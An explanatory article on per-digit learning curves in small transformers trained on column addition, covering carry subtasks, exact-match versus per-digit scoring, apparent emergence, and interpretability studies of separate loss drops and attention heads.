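# Per-digit learning curves and apparent emergence in arithmetic training

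## Column addition, small transformers and the ways of scoring them

A per-digit learning curve plots how well a neural network predicts one digit of an answer against how much training it has had. Researchers draw these curves mostly for small transformers that they train from scratch on arithmetic. These are miniature versions of the networks behind today's language models. Addition and multiplication are suitable tasks because a computer can supply the right answer to any question, and experimenters can score each part of the calculation separately. The curves usually show that a model learns the digits of the answer at different times, often in short bursts.

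The usual accuracy measure counts an answer as right only if every digit is right, so it can stay near zero while the model already gets most digits right, and then climb steeply. Large language models have shown similar climbs on arithmetic and other tasks. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether the models themselves change suddenly or the scoring only makes it look that way.

### Adding by columns

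Quirke and Barez (2023) use 54321 + 77779 = 132100 as their running example in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. The school method of addition works from the units digit, which has the lowest place value, to the leading digit, which has the highest. In each column, it adds the two digits and any 1 passed from the previous column, writes down the last digit of the total, and passes a 1, called the carry, to the next column if the total is 10 or more.

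| Column | Its own digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 7 = 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 7 = 11 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tens column differs from the others because its digits sum to 9, so it produces a carry only when it receives one. Here it receives a 1 from the units column and carries a 1 to the hundreds. A carry that passes through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9 is called a carry chain. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the chain passes through the tens and hundreds columns.

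*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts columns by whether they pass on a carry. If the two digits sum to 8 or less, the column never does. If they sum to 10 or more, it always does. If they sum to 9, it does only when it receives a carry from the columns below. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 fall in the first group, 45 in the second and 10 in the third, so with random digits about one column in ten is uncertain, and two given neighbouring columns are both uncertain in about one sum in a hundred. Runs of uncertain columns are therefore rare, but a single carry into one can change the whole answer. For example, 445 + 554 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000.

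Addition therefore contains several subtasks that an experimenter can score separately. The simplest is to add the two digits of a column and ignore carries. In the example, this gives 121090 (with the leading 1 put in correctly). The second is to add the carry that the neighbouring column produces from its own digits, which gives 132000. The third is to handle carry chains, which corrects the hundreds digit and gives 132100. Quirke, Neo and Barez report that an earlier one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The first two subtasks produce this same wrong answer when the third is missing.

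### What a small transformer does with a sum

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. In language models a token is often a word or part of one, but in most of these experiments each digit and each sign is a separate token. The example with its answer has 18 tokens: five digits, a plus sign, five digits, an equals sign and six digits.

The model holds a list of numbers for each position in the row and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring information to a position from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Quirke and Barez stress that attention heads are the only component that moves information between positions. Column addition depends on them because the two digits of a column are never adjacent. The 3 and the 7 of the hundreds column, for example, are six tokens apart.

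At the equals sign, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It outputs one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. A model that writes digits in the usual order must therefore choose the leading digit first, whereas the school method starts with the units digit.

Small transformers vary in size. Quirke and Barez used a model with one layer and three attention heads. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) and *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) used six-layer models with about 10.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model discussed in much of the debate about sudden abilities, has 175 billion parameters.

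At each training step, the model receives a batch of worked sums, a program measures how badly it predicted the answers (the loss), and an optimiser shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A typical run in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) has 5,000 steps of 64 sums each, or 320,000 sums. There are 10 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), so experimenters can draw new sums at every step, and a model trained like this can't do well by remembering answers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition with fresh sums throughout, and its losses on training and test questions coincided.

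The error measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9, and 0 for 1. A learning curve plots this loss, or some other score, against training steps.

In arithmetic training, the loss curve often looks like a reversed S, as Nanda and Lieberum (2022) describe it in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The loss hardly changes for a while, falls fast, then levels off. The flat stretch is called a plateau and the fall a loss drop. Nanda and Lieberum use the term "phase change" and say they prefer an informal, know-it-when-you-see-it notion to a strict definition. There is no agreed threshold for how fast the loss must fall for the drop to count as abrupt.

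### Three scores

Per-digit loss is the cross-entropy loss at one position of the answer. For position *i* it is

L*ᵢ* = −ln *p*(correct digit at *i*, given the question and the correct digits before *i*),

and the loss for the whole answer is the mean over positions. Quirke and Barez pad their answers to a fixed length, so that 11111 + 22222 gives 033333 and a given position always means the same column. For most positions a model that ignores the question can do no better than give each digit a probability of one tenth, at a loss of 2.30. The leading digit of a five-digit sum is easier. It can only be 0 or 1, about equally often, and so ignorance costs just 0.69. A model that had mastered five positions and still guessed blindly at a sixth in the middle would have a mean loss of 2.30 / 6, or 0.38. On the averaged curve the whole business of learning that digit shows up as a step of this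 height, and if two digits improve together the steps merge.

Per-digit accuracy is the share of test questions on which the digit at a given position is correct. Zhao and colleagues instead plot the error rate at each position, which is 90% for blind guessing. They align answers at the units digit and pad them with zeros, so that a missing leading digit does not shift the other digits into the wrong columns.

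Exact-match accuracy is the share of test questions on which every digit is right. In the worked example, 121090 has two correct digits out of six and 132000 has five, but both score zero. Since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, exact-match accuracy is roughly the product of the per-digit accuracies.

Loss is a continuous metric, so a small change in the model's probabilities changes it by a small amount, whereas even single-digit accuracy has a threshold. If the probability of the correct digit rises from 0.10 to 0.40 while a wrong digit stays at 0.45, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but a model that always outputs its most likely digit is still wrong. A jump in per-digit accuracy therefore does not by itself prove a jump in the probabilities, though it is much better evidence than a jump in exact match.

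Papers do not always make clear which score they use. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports "token-level accuracy" on the predicted sum, which pools the digits, while *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports exact match over the full padded answer, so 90% in one does not mean the same as 90% in the other.

Scoring methods also differ in what the model sees while it answers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) formally describes two modes. Under teacher forcing, the standard method in training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In free generation, it continues from its own output. Experimenters normally measure per-digit loss under teacher forcing, so a mistake at one position cannot affect the next prediction. In free generation, a mistake can affect later tokens,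 and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how errors may then cascade.

If the model always outputs its most likely digit, exact match is the same whether the model is given the correct earlier digits or generates freely. A model that would choose correctly at every position given correct earlier digits gets the first digit right in free generation, so it predicts the second from a correct digit, and so on to the end. The two modes differ only in how many digits are wrong after the first mistake. With random sampling, their agreement on exact match is only approximate. Zhao and colleagues score sampled answers by default, which adds some noise to their error rates, but they got similar curves when they repeated the addition experiments with the most likely digit at each position.

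### Plain and reversed output

The experimenter chooses the order in which the model writes the digits of the answer. Plain output puts the leading digit first, as in 128 + 367 = 495, and reversed output puts the units digit first, as in 128 + 367 = 594. Lee and colleagues, who give these examples, also explain why the order should matter. A method that writes the leading digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers, because a carry from the units column may propagate all the way up. Writing the units digit first requires only the two digits of the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step. The output doesn't show the carry, but it can be worked out from the column's two digits and the corresponding digit of the answer. For example, if 2 and 7 in the tens column produce a 0, a carry must have come in and another must go out.

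In their experiments on three-digit addition, a model with plain output levelled off at just over 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed output, the same architecture went from failure to near-perfect addition as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Reversal has a drawback under free generation, though, because a wrong early digit can lead to wrong carries in the digits after it.

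### Jumps along two axes

This discussion takes the word "emergent" from work on much larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. The paper's examples include three-digit addition and subtraction, at which GPT-3 succeeded only with 13 billion parameters or more.

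The horizontal axis of that graph is model size, or the amount of computation used in training, which tends to grow with size. Each point is a separate, finished model. On a learning curve, the horizontal axis is training steps, and every point is the same model at a different moment. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Nanda and colleagues, among others, use "emergent" for jumps along either axis and for jumps as the amount of training data grows, like the one Lee and colleagues found. But jumps along the two axes need different evidence. An experimenter can measure a training run at every step and see whether a change took ten steps or ten thousand. A comparison between sizes has only as many points as there are models, so a steep line between two points may hide a gradual slope.

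Grokking is a special case of apparent emergence during training. In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), accuracy on unseen questions rose from chance to near perfect long after the model had fitted its training questions. This effect depends on training repeatedly on a limited set of questions. When Nanda and colleagues used fresh sums at every step, they saw no grokking, but the loss still dropped separately for the digits of the answer.

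Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match on long answers may make accumulated small improvements look like emergence, and others later argued that the choice of metric accounts for most reported cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the matter as contested. Part of the disagreement is about definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong metric but grows continuously under a finer one. The rest is factual, and for arithmetic, per-digit curves can help settle whether the model changed abruptly or only its score did. Exact match could rise steeply because every digit improved steadily, or because the loss suddenly dropped on the last digit the model had yet to learn.

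## How accuracy on single digits combines into accuracy on whole numbers

A model that samples its answer gets a number right only if it draws the correct digit at the first position, then at the second, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

*P*(whole answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the correct digit at position *i*, given the question and the correct digits before it. The formula above follows from the chain rule of probability. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) writes the probability of a full token sequence in the same way, and keeping only the factors for the answer positions gives this formula. It holds for any model and for plain or reversed output. It does not assume that the digits are independent, because each factor is conditioned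 on the earlier digits.

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of the per-digit losses:

−ln *P*(whole answer) = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

For example, if a six-digit answer has a loss of 0.10 at every position, the total loss is 0.60 and the probability of the whole answer is e^−0.60, or about 0.55.

When answers vary in length, the product must also include the probability that the model stops at the right place. Digit scores can miss errors in length. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cut surplus high-order digits from an overlong answer before comparing it with the correct one. A model that wrote 21495 instead of 1495 would have no digit errors on their score, but it would fail exact match.

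The condition "given the correct digits before it" can make a large difference. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes a test of two of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models on 592 × 392 = 232064. When the experimenters supplied the first five digits, the smaller model's confidence in the final 4 was double what it was when the model generated the whole answer, and the larger model's was more than triple. This is odd, since the units digit of a product depends only on the units digits of the two factors (here 2 × 2). Multiplying the per-digit figures together with the free-generation figure for the last digit would therefore give a result two or three times too low.

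### Averages and thresholds

The identity holds for each question but generally not for averages over questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half. It will get 50.5% of sampled answers right, but its mean total loss is 2.30, which would imply an accuracy of only e^−2.30, or 10%. By Jensen's inequality, the average probability can never be lower than the figure computed from the mean loss, so that figure is a lower bound on sampled exact match rather than an estimate of it.

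Greedy decoding always picks the most likely digit, so it gets a position right only when the correct digit has the highest probability. For example, a model might have a total loss of 2.30 on a six-digit answer. If all of the loss comes from one digit that the model guesses at random, exact-match accuracy is about 10% with either greedy decoding or sampling. If the loss is spread evenly across the six digits, each correct digit has a probability of 0.68. Sampling still gives 10% accuracy, but greedy decoding gives 100%, because a probability above 0.5 is always the largest.

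A low enough mean loss guarantees high exact-match accuracy under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks a digit whose probability is above 0.5, so it can get a question wrong only if the total loss on that question is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong answers is therefore at most the mean total loss per question divided by 0.69. Quirke and colleagues stopped training when the mean loss per output token was very low, for example 2 × 10⁻⁸. A five-digit sum in their format has seven output tokens (a sign and six digits). If that mean held over all questions, greedy decoding would get at most about one in five million wrong.

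### Multiplying average accuracies

Learning curves often show per-digit accuracy averaged over a test set. Multiplying those averages to estimate whole-number accuracy assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one digit makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely on the same question.

If a model gets each of two digits right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right on 81% of questions. If the mistakes always fall on the same questions, the figure is 90%, and if they never do, it is 80%. Exact-match accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy of the worst digit, or lower than 100% minus the sum of the digits' error rates. For six digits at 90% each, these limits are 90% and 40%, and independent mistakes would give 53%.

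If each digit is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, an *L*-digit answer is entirely correct with probability *p*^*L*. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) combine this formula with a smooth improvement in *p* as model size increases. They acknowledge that errors are not independent and that the error rate is not constant across tokens, but they use the formula because it reproduces the general shape of the reported jumps.

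For some models, assuming that token errors are independent gives a poor estimate of whole-answer accuracy. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers with a restricted architecture whose learned computation they could extract as Python code. On sums of one- and two-digit numbers, their best initial model got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. The scored part of an answer has three to five tokens, so with independent errors, between 24% and 42% of answers would be correct. The difference is probably due to filler tokens after short answers, which count towards the score. If the model nearly always gets the filler right, it must get at least one real digit wrong in almost every answer.

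With more attention heads and a different mix of training questions, token accuracy rose 19 points to 94.09%, and whole-answer accuracy rose almost 74 points to 76.30%. The product of the token accuracies fits well here, since it gives 74% to 83% for answers of three to five tokens.

### Digits learned one after another

Suppose a model samples its answers and learns the six digits of an answer at different times. On every question, the correct digit at each position has a probability of 0.10 before the model learns that position and 0.99 afterwards. (In real five-digit addition, the leading digit would start near 0.5.) The chain rule then gives exact-match accuracy as the product of the six probabilities, without approximation.

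| Digits learned | Mean digit accuracy | Total loss | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0% | 13.82 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 11.52 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 9.23 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 6.94 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 4.65 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 2.35 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 99.0% | 0.06 | 94% |

Each digit the model learns raises mean accuracy by about 15 points, lowers total loss by 2.29 and multiplies exact match by 9.9. The early increases in exact match are too small to see on a linear vertical axis. On a test set of 1,000 questions, the model would get about one answer right after learning three digits and ten after learning four. Learning the last digit raises exact match from 9.5% to 94%.

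This jump doesn't depend on how the errors overlap. If five digits are each right on 99% of questions and the sixth on 10%, exact match must lie between 5% and 10%. Once each of the six reaches 99%, it must lie between 94% and 99%.

While the model learns the sixth digit, exact match is 0.95 times the accuracy of that digit. The timing and steepness of the jump in exact match therefore depend on the last digit's learning curve. Exact match rises over the same number of training steps as that digit's accuracy, whether that is 100 or 10,000. All-or-nothing scoring nearly hides the five earlier improvements, but it doesn't make the last one appear faster.

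The result is different if all the digits improve together. In this example, each digit's accuracy rises from 10% to 100% along the same S-shaped logistic curve, taking 1,000 steps to go from 19% to 91%. If errors are independent, exact match is the sixth power of digit accuracy. It reaches 10% only when each digit is at 68%, about 640 steps after the digits pass 19%, and takes about 760 more steps to reach 90%. That rise is about a quarter shorter than the digits' 1,000 steps, so the delay is the larger effect. Gains in digit accuracy are amplified more near the top, where raising each digit from 98% to 99% raises exact match from 89% to 94%.

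### Adding without carries

A model can also learn one subtask of the calculation for all columns at once. The figures here are calculations for hypothetical models that apply a rule perfectly, not measurements. They assume five-digit addition with every digit, including the first, drawn uniformly from 0 to 9.

A model that adds each column and ignores all carries always writes 0 as the leading digit. Each of its digits is right exactly when no carry comes into that column. A column produces a carry with probability 0.45 if it receives none and 0.55 if it receives one, because the 10 digit pairs that sum to 9 produce a carry only when they receive one. The units column receives none, so it produces a carry 45% of the time. The tens column produces one with probability 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, and the probability approaches one half in later columns.

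Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, give a formula for the average carry in a sum of any number of random integers in any base. For two numbers in base ten, the chance of a carry out of the *j*-th column from the right is ½(1 − 10^−*j*), which agrees with these figures.

The table also includes a model that handles carries from the neighbouring column but not carry chains.

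| Answer digit | Chance of a carry coming in | Accuracy ignoring carries | Accuracy with neighbouring carries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Hundreds | 49.5% | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| Thousands | 49.95% | 50.05% | 95.05% |
| Ten-thousands | 49.995% | 50.005% | 95.005% |
| Hundred-thousands | 49.9995% | 50.0005% | 95.0005% |
| **Mean of the six** | | 59.3% | 96.8% |
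| **Product of the six** | | 3.5% | 81.9% |
| **Exact match** | | 5.0% | 82.6% |

The carry-ignoring model gets a whole answer right only when no column produces a carry, which means the digits in each of the five columns must sum to 9 or less. This is true of 55 of the 100 digit pairs, so exact match is 0.55⁵, or 5.0%. Multiplying the digit accuracies gives 3.5%, because it ignores the correlation between carries in adjacent columns. A column that receives no carry has a 55% chance of passing none on, compared with about 50% for columns in general. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (Moj, 2026) derives this correlation, which in base ten is 0.1 between neighbouring columns and 0.01 between columns two apart. Over five columns, these small correlations make exact match almost 50% higher than the product of the digit accuracies.

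A model that uses neighbouring carries makes a mistake only when a column's digits sum to 9 and that column receives a carry. The hundreds digit is wrong when the tens column sums to 9 (10%) and the units column produces a carry (45%), so its error rate is 4.5%.

For whole answers, one has to count the sums in which this never happens. That means no column with a sum of 10 or more may have a column with a sum of exactly 9 immediately to its left. Moj gives a rule for such counts. If *a*(*L*) is the number of acceptable ways to fill *L* columns, then in base ten

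*a*(*L*) = 100 *a*(*L* − 1) − 450 *a*(*L* − 2), with *a*(0) = 1 and *a*(1) = 100.

The first term counts the ways to put any of the 100 digit pairs to the left of an acceptable shorter sum. The second subtracts the cases in which the last two columns form the forbidden pattern, of which there are 45 × 10 = 450 for each way of filling the columns before them. The counts are 9,550 for two columns, 910,000 for three, 86,702,500 for four and 8,260,750,000 for five. The five-column count is 82.6% of the 10 billion possible sums.

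A model that could also follow a carry through one column with a sum of 9, but not through two in a row, would do much better. It would fail only when a column with a sum of 10 or more had two columns with a sum of 9 directly to its left. This pattern can occur in three places across five columns, so the failure rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%, and exact match is 98.65%.

Quirke and colleagues write that an earlier one-layer model reached 99% accuracy using only column sums and neighbouring carries, but those two subtasks would give 82.6% on uniform questions. Either the model also handled the shorter chains, or the 99% refers to something other than whole answers to uniform questions.

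Exact match and digit accuracy also give the subtasks different weights. Before a model learns anything about the columns, guessing gives it a mean digit accuracy of 17% and an exact match of 0.0005%. Learning column sums raises these to 59% and 5%. Learning neighbouring carries then adds 37 points to digit accuracy and 78 to exact match, and learning carry chains adds the remaining 3 and 17 points.

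Learning column sums accounts for most of the drop in loss. A model that knows a column's sum but nothing about the carry can narrow the answer to two digits, and it minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of about one half. Its loss at that position then falls from 2.30 to about 0.69, which is 70% of the way to zero, before it learns to use carries. In measured runs of five-digit addition, digits and carry subtasks each have their own loss drops, so learning is staggered across both digits and subtasks in the same run.

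### Sums that look smooth

Averaging the loss over positions has the opposite effect, because overlapping drops merge. Suppose a model learns six digits, the loss on each digit drops over 1,000 steps, and a new drop begins every 500 steps. Two digits are then improving at any moment between step 500 and step 3,000. If each drop is a straight line, the mean loss falls at a constant rate over that period, and the individual drops are not visible in the curve.

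When a model learns many skills, its total loss can look smooth even if it learns each skill in a single jump. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a model that learns separate skills in order of how often they are needed in the data. The total loss is the combined frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. Suppose the frequencies fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Learning the most common skill removes 61% of the initial loss, but the tenth removes 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%, so the total would look smooth after the first few skills.

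*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) provides a possible example by comparing training runs of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In the ordinary run, the model's use of short word sequences improved abruptly at all context lengths at once. In a run where the experimenters suppressed a type of attention that follows grammatical structure, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest contexts, and the overall loss fell much more gradually. According to the paper, this staggering is a clue to the difference between the runs but may not explain it.

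*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) starts from the same idea, that many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve, and tracks the loss on individual examples and groups of examples. With ordinary text, unlike arithmetic, researchers first have to identify the separate skills.

Scoring each digit separately isn't enough to determine what happens inside the network, because even one digit's loss combines the effects of many components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, cites experiments on attention heads that learn to continue repeated patterns. Many of these heads developed gradually and their contributions were largely additive, yet the model's overall performance changed sharply.

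## Five-digit addition: separate loss drops for each digit and each carry subtask

In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum published a study of grokking, mostly about a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. To see how common loss drops are, they also trained small models on a few other tasks, including ordinary five-digit addition. Quirke and Barez followed up on the addition experiment in October 2023 and split the loss curves further by the kind of carrying each question requires.

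Nanda and Lieberum number the digits from the left, so token 0 is the leading digit. Quirke and Barez number them from the right, starting with the units digit as digit 0, so their "digit 3" is the thousands digit.

### Six digits, six drops

Nanda and Lieberum trained a one-layer model on sums such as 13452 + 58321 = 071773. The loss averaged over the six answer digits fell in a series of bumps, and the loss on each digit had its own drop. With 15-digit numbers, whose sums have 16 digits, they found 16 drops.

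Nanda and colleagues plot one five-digit run in detail. The loss on the leading digit starts to fall around step 150, and the loss on the ten-thousands digit starts to fall around step 270. The second drop is invisible on the averaged curve because it overlaps with the end of the first.

Per-digit loss is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced these drops. Nanda and Lieberum did not report how many steps each drop lasts, so it is less clear how abrupt the drops are.

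The order of the drops varied between runs, though the drops for the leading digit and the ten-thousands digit tended to come first. Nanda and Lieberum called this weird. They expected the units digit to be the easiest because it never receives a carry.

Part of the answer may be that the leading digit is easy to approximate. It is 1 if the top column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The two digits in that column determine whether it does, unless they sum to 9. A model that looks only at this column and guesses when the sum is 9 therefore gets the leading digit right on 95% of random questions. It only has to tell whether the sum is above or below 9, whereas for the units digit it has to find the right one of ten digits.

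Quirke and Barez also found that the loss on the ten-thousands digit started lower and stayed lower than the loss on the tens, hundreds and thousands. The difference persisted with different random seeds and in 10-digit and 15-digit sums. The previous argument does not apply here, because the ten-thousands digit changes whenever a carry comes in from below. Their model uses all its attention heads at the equals sign, one step before it needs the ten-thousands digit. They assumed that this extra computation speeds up learning, but had not worked out the details.

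### Why a loss might drop

The separate parts of a loss can also drop together. Nanda and Lieberum also trained a one-layer model on sequences of tokens from 0 to 19. Exactly one token in each sequence was 10 or higher, and the model had to output that token at the end. This takes ten rules, which they call skip trigrams, one for each token from 10 to 19. Each rule had its own loss drop, but all ten came at about the same time, and the total loss curve was less bumpy than the one for addition. They attribute this to the ten rules being equally complex, whereas some digits of a sum are much harder to learn than others.

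They argue that the drops occur because a model's components depend on each other. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. Their main example is the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. One attention head passes each token's identity to the token after it. A second head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed it. On random tokens with one repeated stretch, neither head lowers the loss without the other. The gradient towards each head is therefore almost zero at the start of training and grows as the other head improves.

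A small calculation shows how such dependence creates a plateau. Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, it works in proportion to their product, and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². Gradient descent then changes *a* at the rate *b*(1 − *ab*) and *b* at the rate *a*(1 − *ab*), so each part grows at a speed that depends on the other. If the two start equal, their product *u* = *ab* obeys

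d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(1 − *u*),

which gives an S-shaped logistic curve. From a starting strength of 0.01 for each part, *u* needs 3.5 units of time to reach 10% and then only 2.2 more to reach 90%. From a starting strength of 0.001, the wait grows to 5.8 units but the climb still takes 2.2. A circuit with one part and a loss of ½(1 − *a*)² has no plateau, since it improves fastest at the beginning. The real networks have thousands of parameters and a different loss, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

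To explain where the parts get their initial strength, Nanda and Lieberum favour the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains faint versions of many circuits, and that training amplifies the useful ones. For instance, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous token, which may be enough to give the second head a small gradient.

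Carrying has the same structure. One component must detect that a column produces a carry and another must add the 1, and neither is useful without the other.

Nanda and Lieberum called the explanation "fairly speculative", and Nanda and colleagues still presented it as a hypothesis in 2023. Neither work shows the gradients on the separate parts growing together. Nanda and Lieberum had not reverse-engineered the addition model, so they could not say which parts its circuits have. They also left open whether the drops depend on their optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates. Measurements inside a model during a plateau, which a later section covers, test the idea more directly.

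They also speculated that large models learn in the same way, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops. The ten-thousands digit is a small example, since its drop was hidden among only six digits. But gradual learning would also produce a smooth curve, so smoothness is not evidence for the idea. Nanda later wrote that the idea needs much more evidence from real language models.

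### Three subtasks and a predicted order

Nanda and Lieberum had shown that each digit has its own drop in loss, but they had not said what the model learns in each. Quirke (2023) proposed an answer before running any experiments, in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, a report from a weekend-style research competition.

The table gives the proposal's estimates of how accurate a digit becomes with each of the three subtasks described earlier, along with examples from Quirke and Barez. The last column is calculated for random questions and a digit in the thousands place or higher. It assumes the model splits its probability evenly wherever it can't tell whether a carry comes in.

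| Subtask | Example | Digit accuracy once learned | Share of the digit's loss removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the column's two digits, ignoring carries | 11111 + 22222 = 33333 | 50% | 70% |
| Use a carry from the neighbouring column | 11811 + 22222 = 34033 | 95% | 27% |
| Pass a carry through a column whose digits sum to 9 | 17811 + 22222 = 40033 | 100% | 3% |

In the second example, 8 + 2 in the hundreds column produces a carry into the thousands. In the third, the thousands column has 7 + 2 = 9, so the same carry raises it to 10 and changes the 3 in the ten-thousands place to a 4.

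Quirke and Barez kept this scheme and used it to predict the order in which the subtasks are learned. Subtasks that are common and reduce loss a lot should be learned early. Using a carry depends on detecting one, so it should be learned after the plain sum. Carrying through a 9 is rare and depends on the other steps, so it should be learned last. Quirke and Barez describe the gains of 50% and 5% as reductions in loss, but the figures fit accuracy. Measured by loss, the plain sum contributes even more and the last subtask even less, which strengthens the prediction.

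Quirke also predicted that the columns would be learned in order from the units upwards, because each column needs the carry from the one below. The report cites as support Nanda and Lieberum's remark that tokens 0 and 1 tend to be learned first. This assumes that token 0 is the units digit, but it is the leading digit, so the observation counts against the prediction.

The columns also depend on each other less than the prediction implies. To determine whether the tens column produces a carry of its own, a model needs only the two tens digits of the question, which are in its input even if it hasn't learned to write the tens digit of the answer. It must combine information from several columns only for carry chains. For most questions, a model can therefore learn the thousands digit before the tens digit.

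### The curves for the thousands digit

Quirke and Barez trained their one-layer, three-head model on 1.8 million questions, or 0.018% of all possible ones. They made long carry chains more frequent in the training data because such chains are rare.

The six answer digits again had separate loss curves. The researchers then sorted the training data into three non-overlapping groups: cases that need only the plain sum (61% of the data), cases that also need a carry from the neighbouring column (33%), and cases that need a carry through a 9 (6%). These percentages appear to be shares of single digits rather than of whole questions. Across the five columns of random questions, 61% of the digits need only the plain sum, but only 5% of random five-digit questions involve no carry.

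For the thousands digit, the first two groups go through three phases. At first, both have the same high loss. Then both losses fall quickly, with the plain-sum group ahead of the carry group. Finally, both losses decline slowly. The tens and hundreds digits show the same pattern.

Quirke and Barez suggest that the phases correspond to memorisation, discovery of the algorithm and clean-up, but "memorisation" doesn't fit the first phase well. The model saw new questions at every step, so memorising old ones would hardly have lowered the loss on the next batch, and the curves show no sign of it. The first phase would look the same if it were just a plateau before the model found anything useful.

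The lag between the two groups matches the predicted order, but it is limited evidence because it doesn't show when the model starts to use carries. A model that can add the thousands column but can't yet detect carries minimises its loss by splitting its probability evenly between the two possible digits. The loss curves for the two groups then coincide, and they stay together if the model later learns to detect carries equally well in both directions. A gap opens only if the model gives more probability to the answer without a carry. With a 70:30 split, for example, the loss is 0.36 on questions without a carry and 1.20 on questions with one. The gap therefore shows that the model favours the plain sum for a while.

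The third group has a much noisier curve. According to Quirke and Barez, the model has low loss when a carry passes through a single column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100, and high loss when it passes through two or more, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. The group includes both kinds of cases, so its average loss varies with the mix in each batch. The small sample probably adds to the noise, since 6% of a batch of 64 is about four cases.

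At the end of training, the reported loss is below 0.001 on the two leading digits, 0.003 on the thousands, 0.008 on the hundreds, 0.046 on the tens and 0.001 on the units. The tens digit never needs a carry through a 9, so its subtasks alone would make it the second-easiest digit, but it has by far the highest loss. Apart from the units, the losses rise from the highest place to the lowest.

Both experiments tracked loss rather than exact-match accuracy, but these figures also give a lower bound on accuracy. The six losses sum to at most 0.06, so if the model sampled its answers, it would get at least 94% of them completely right on this mix of questions. The tens digit accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining loss, so almost any further rise in exact match at this stage would have to come from that digit.

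### Separate heads for separate subtasks

The finished network provides stronger evidence that the subtasks are distinct. Quirke and Barez ablated one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its average. On questions that need only the plain sum, ablating either of two heads raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Ablating the third raised it to 3.7, which is worse than the 2.30 that blind guessing would give. The third head therefore supplies the plain sum, and these questions barely need the other two.

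The heads also attend to different columns. When the model computes the thousands digit, the head for the plain sum attends to the thousands column, another attends to the hundreds, where a carry into the thousands would come from, and the last attends to the tens.

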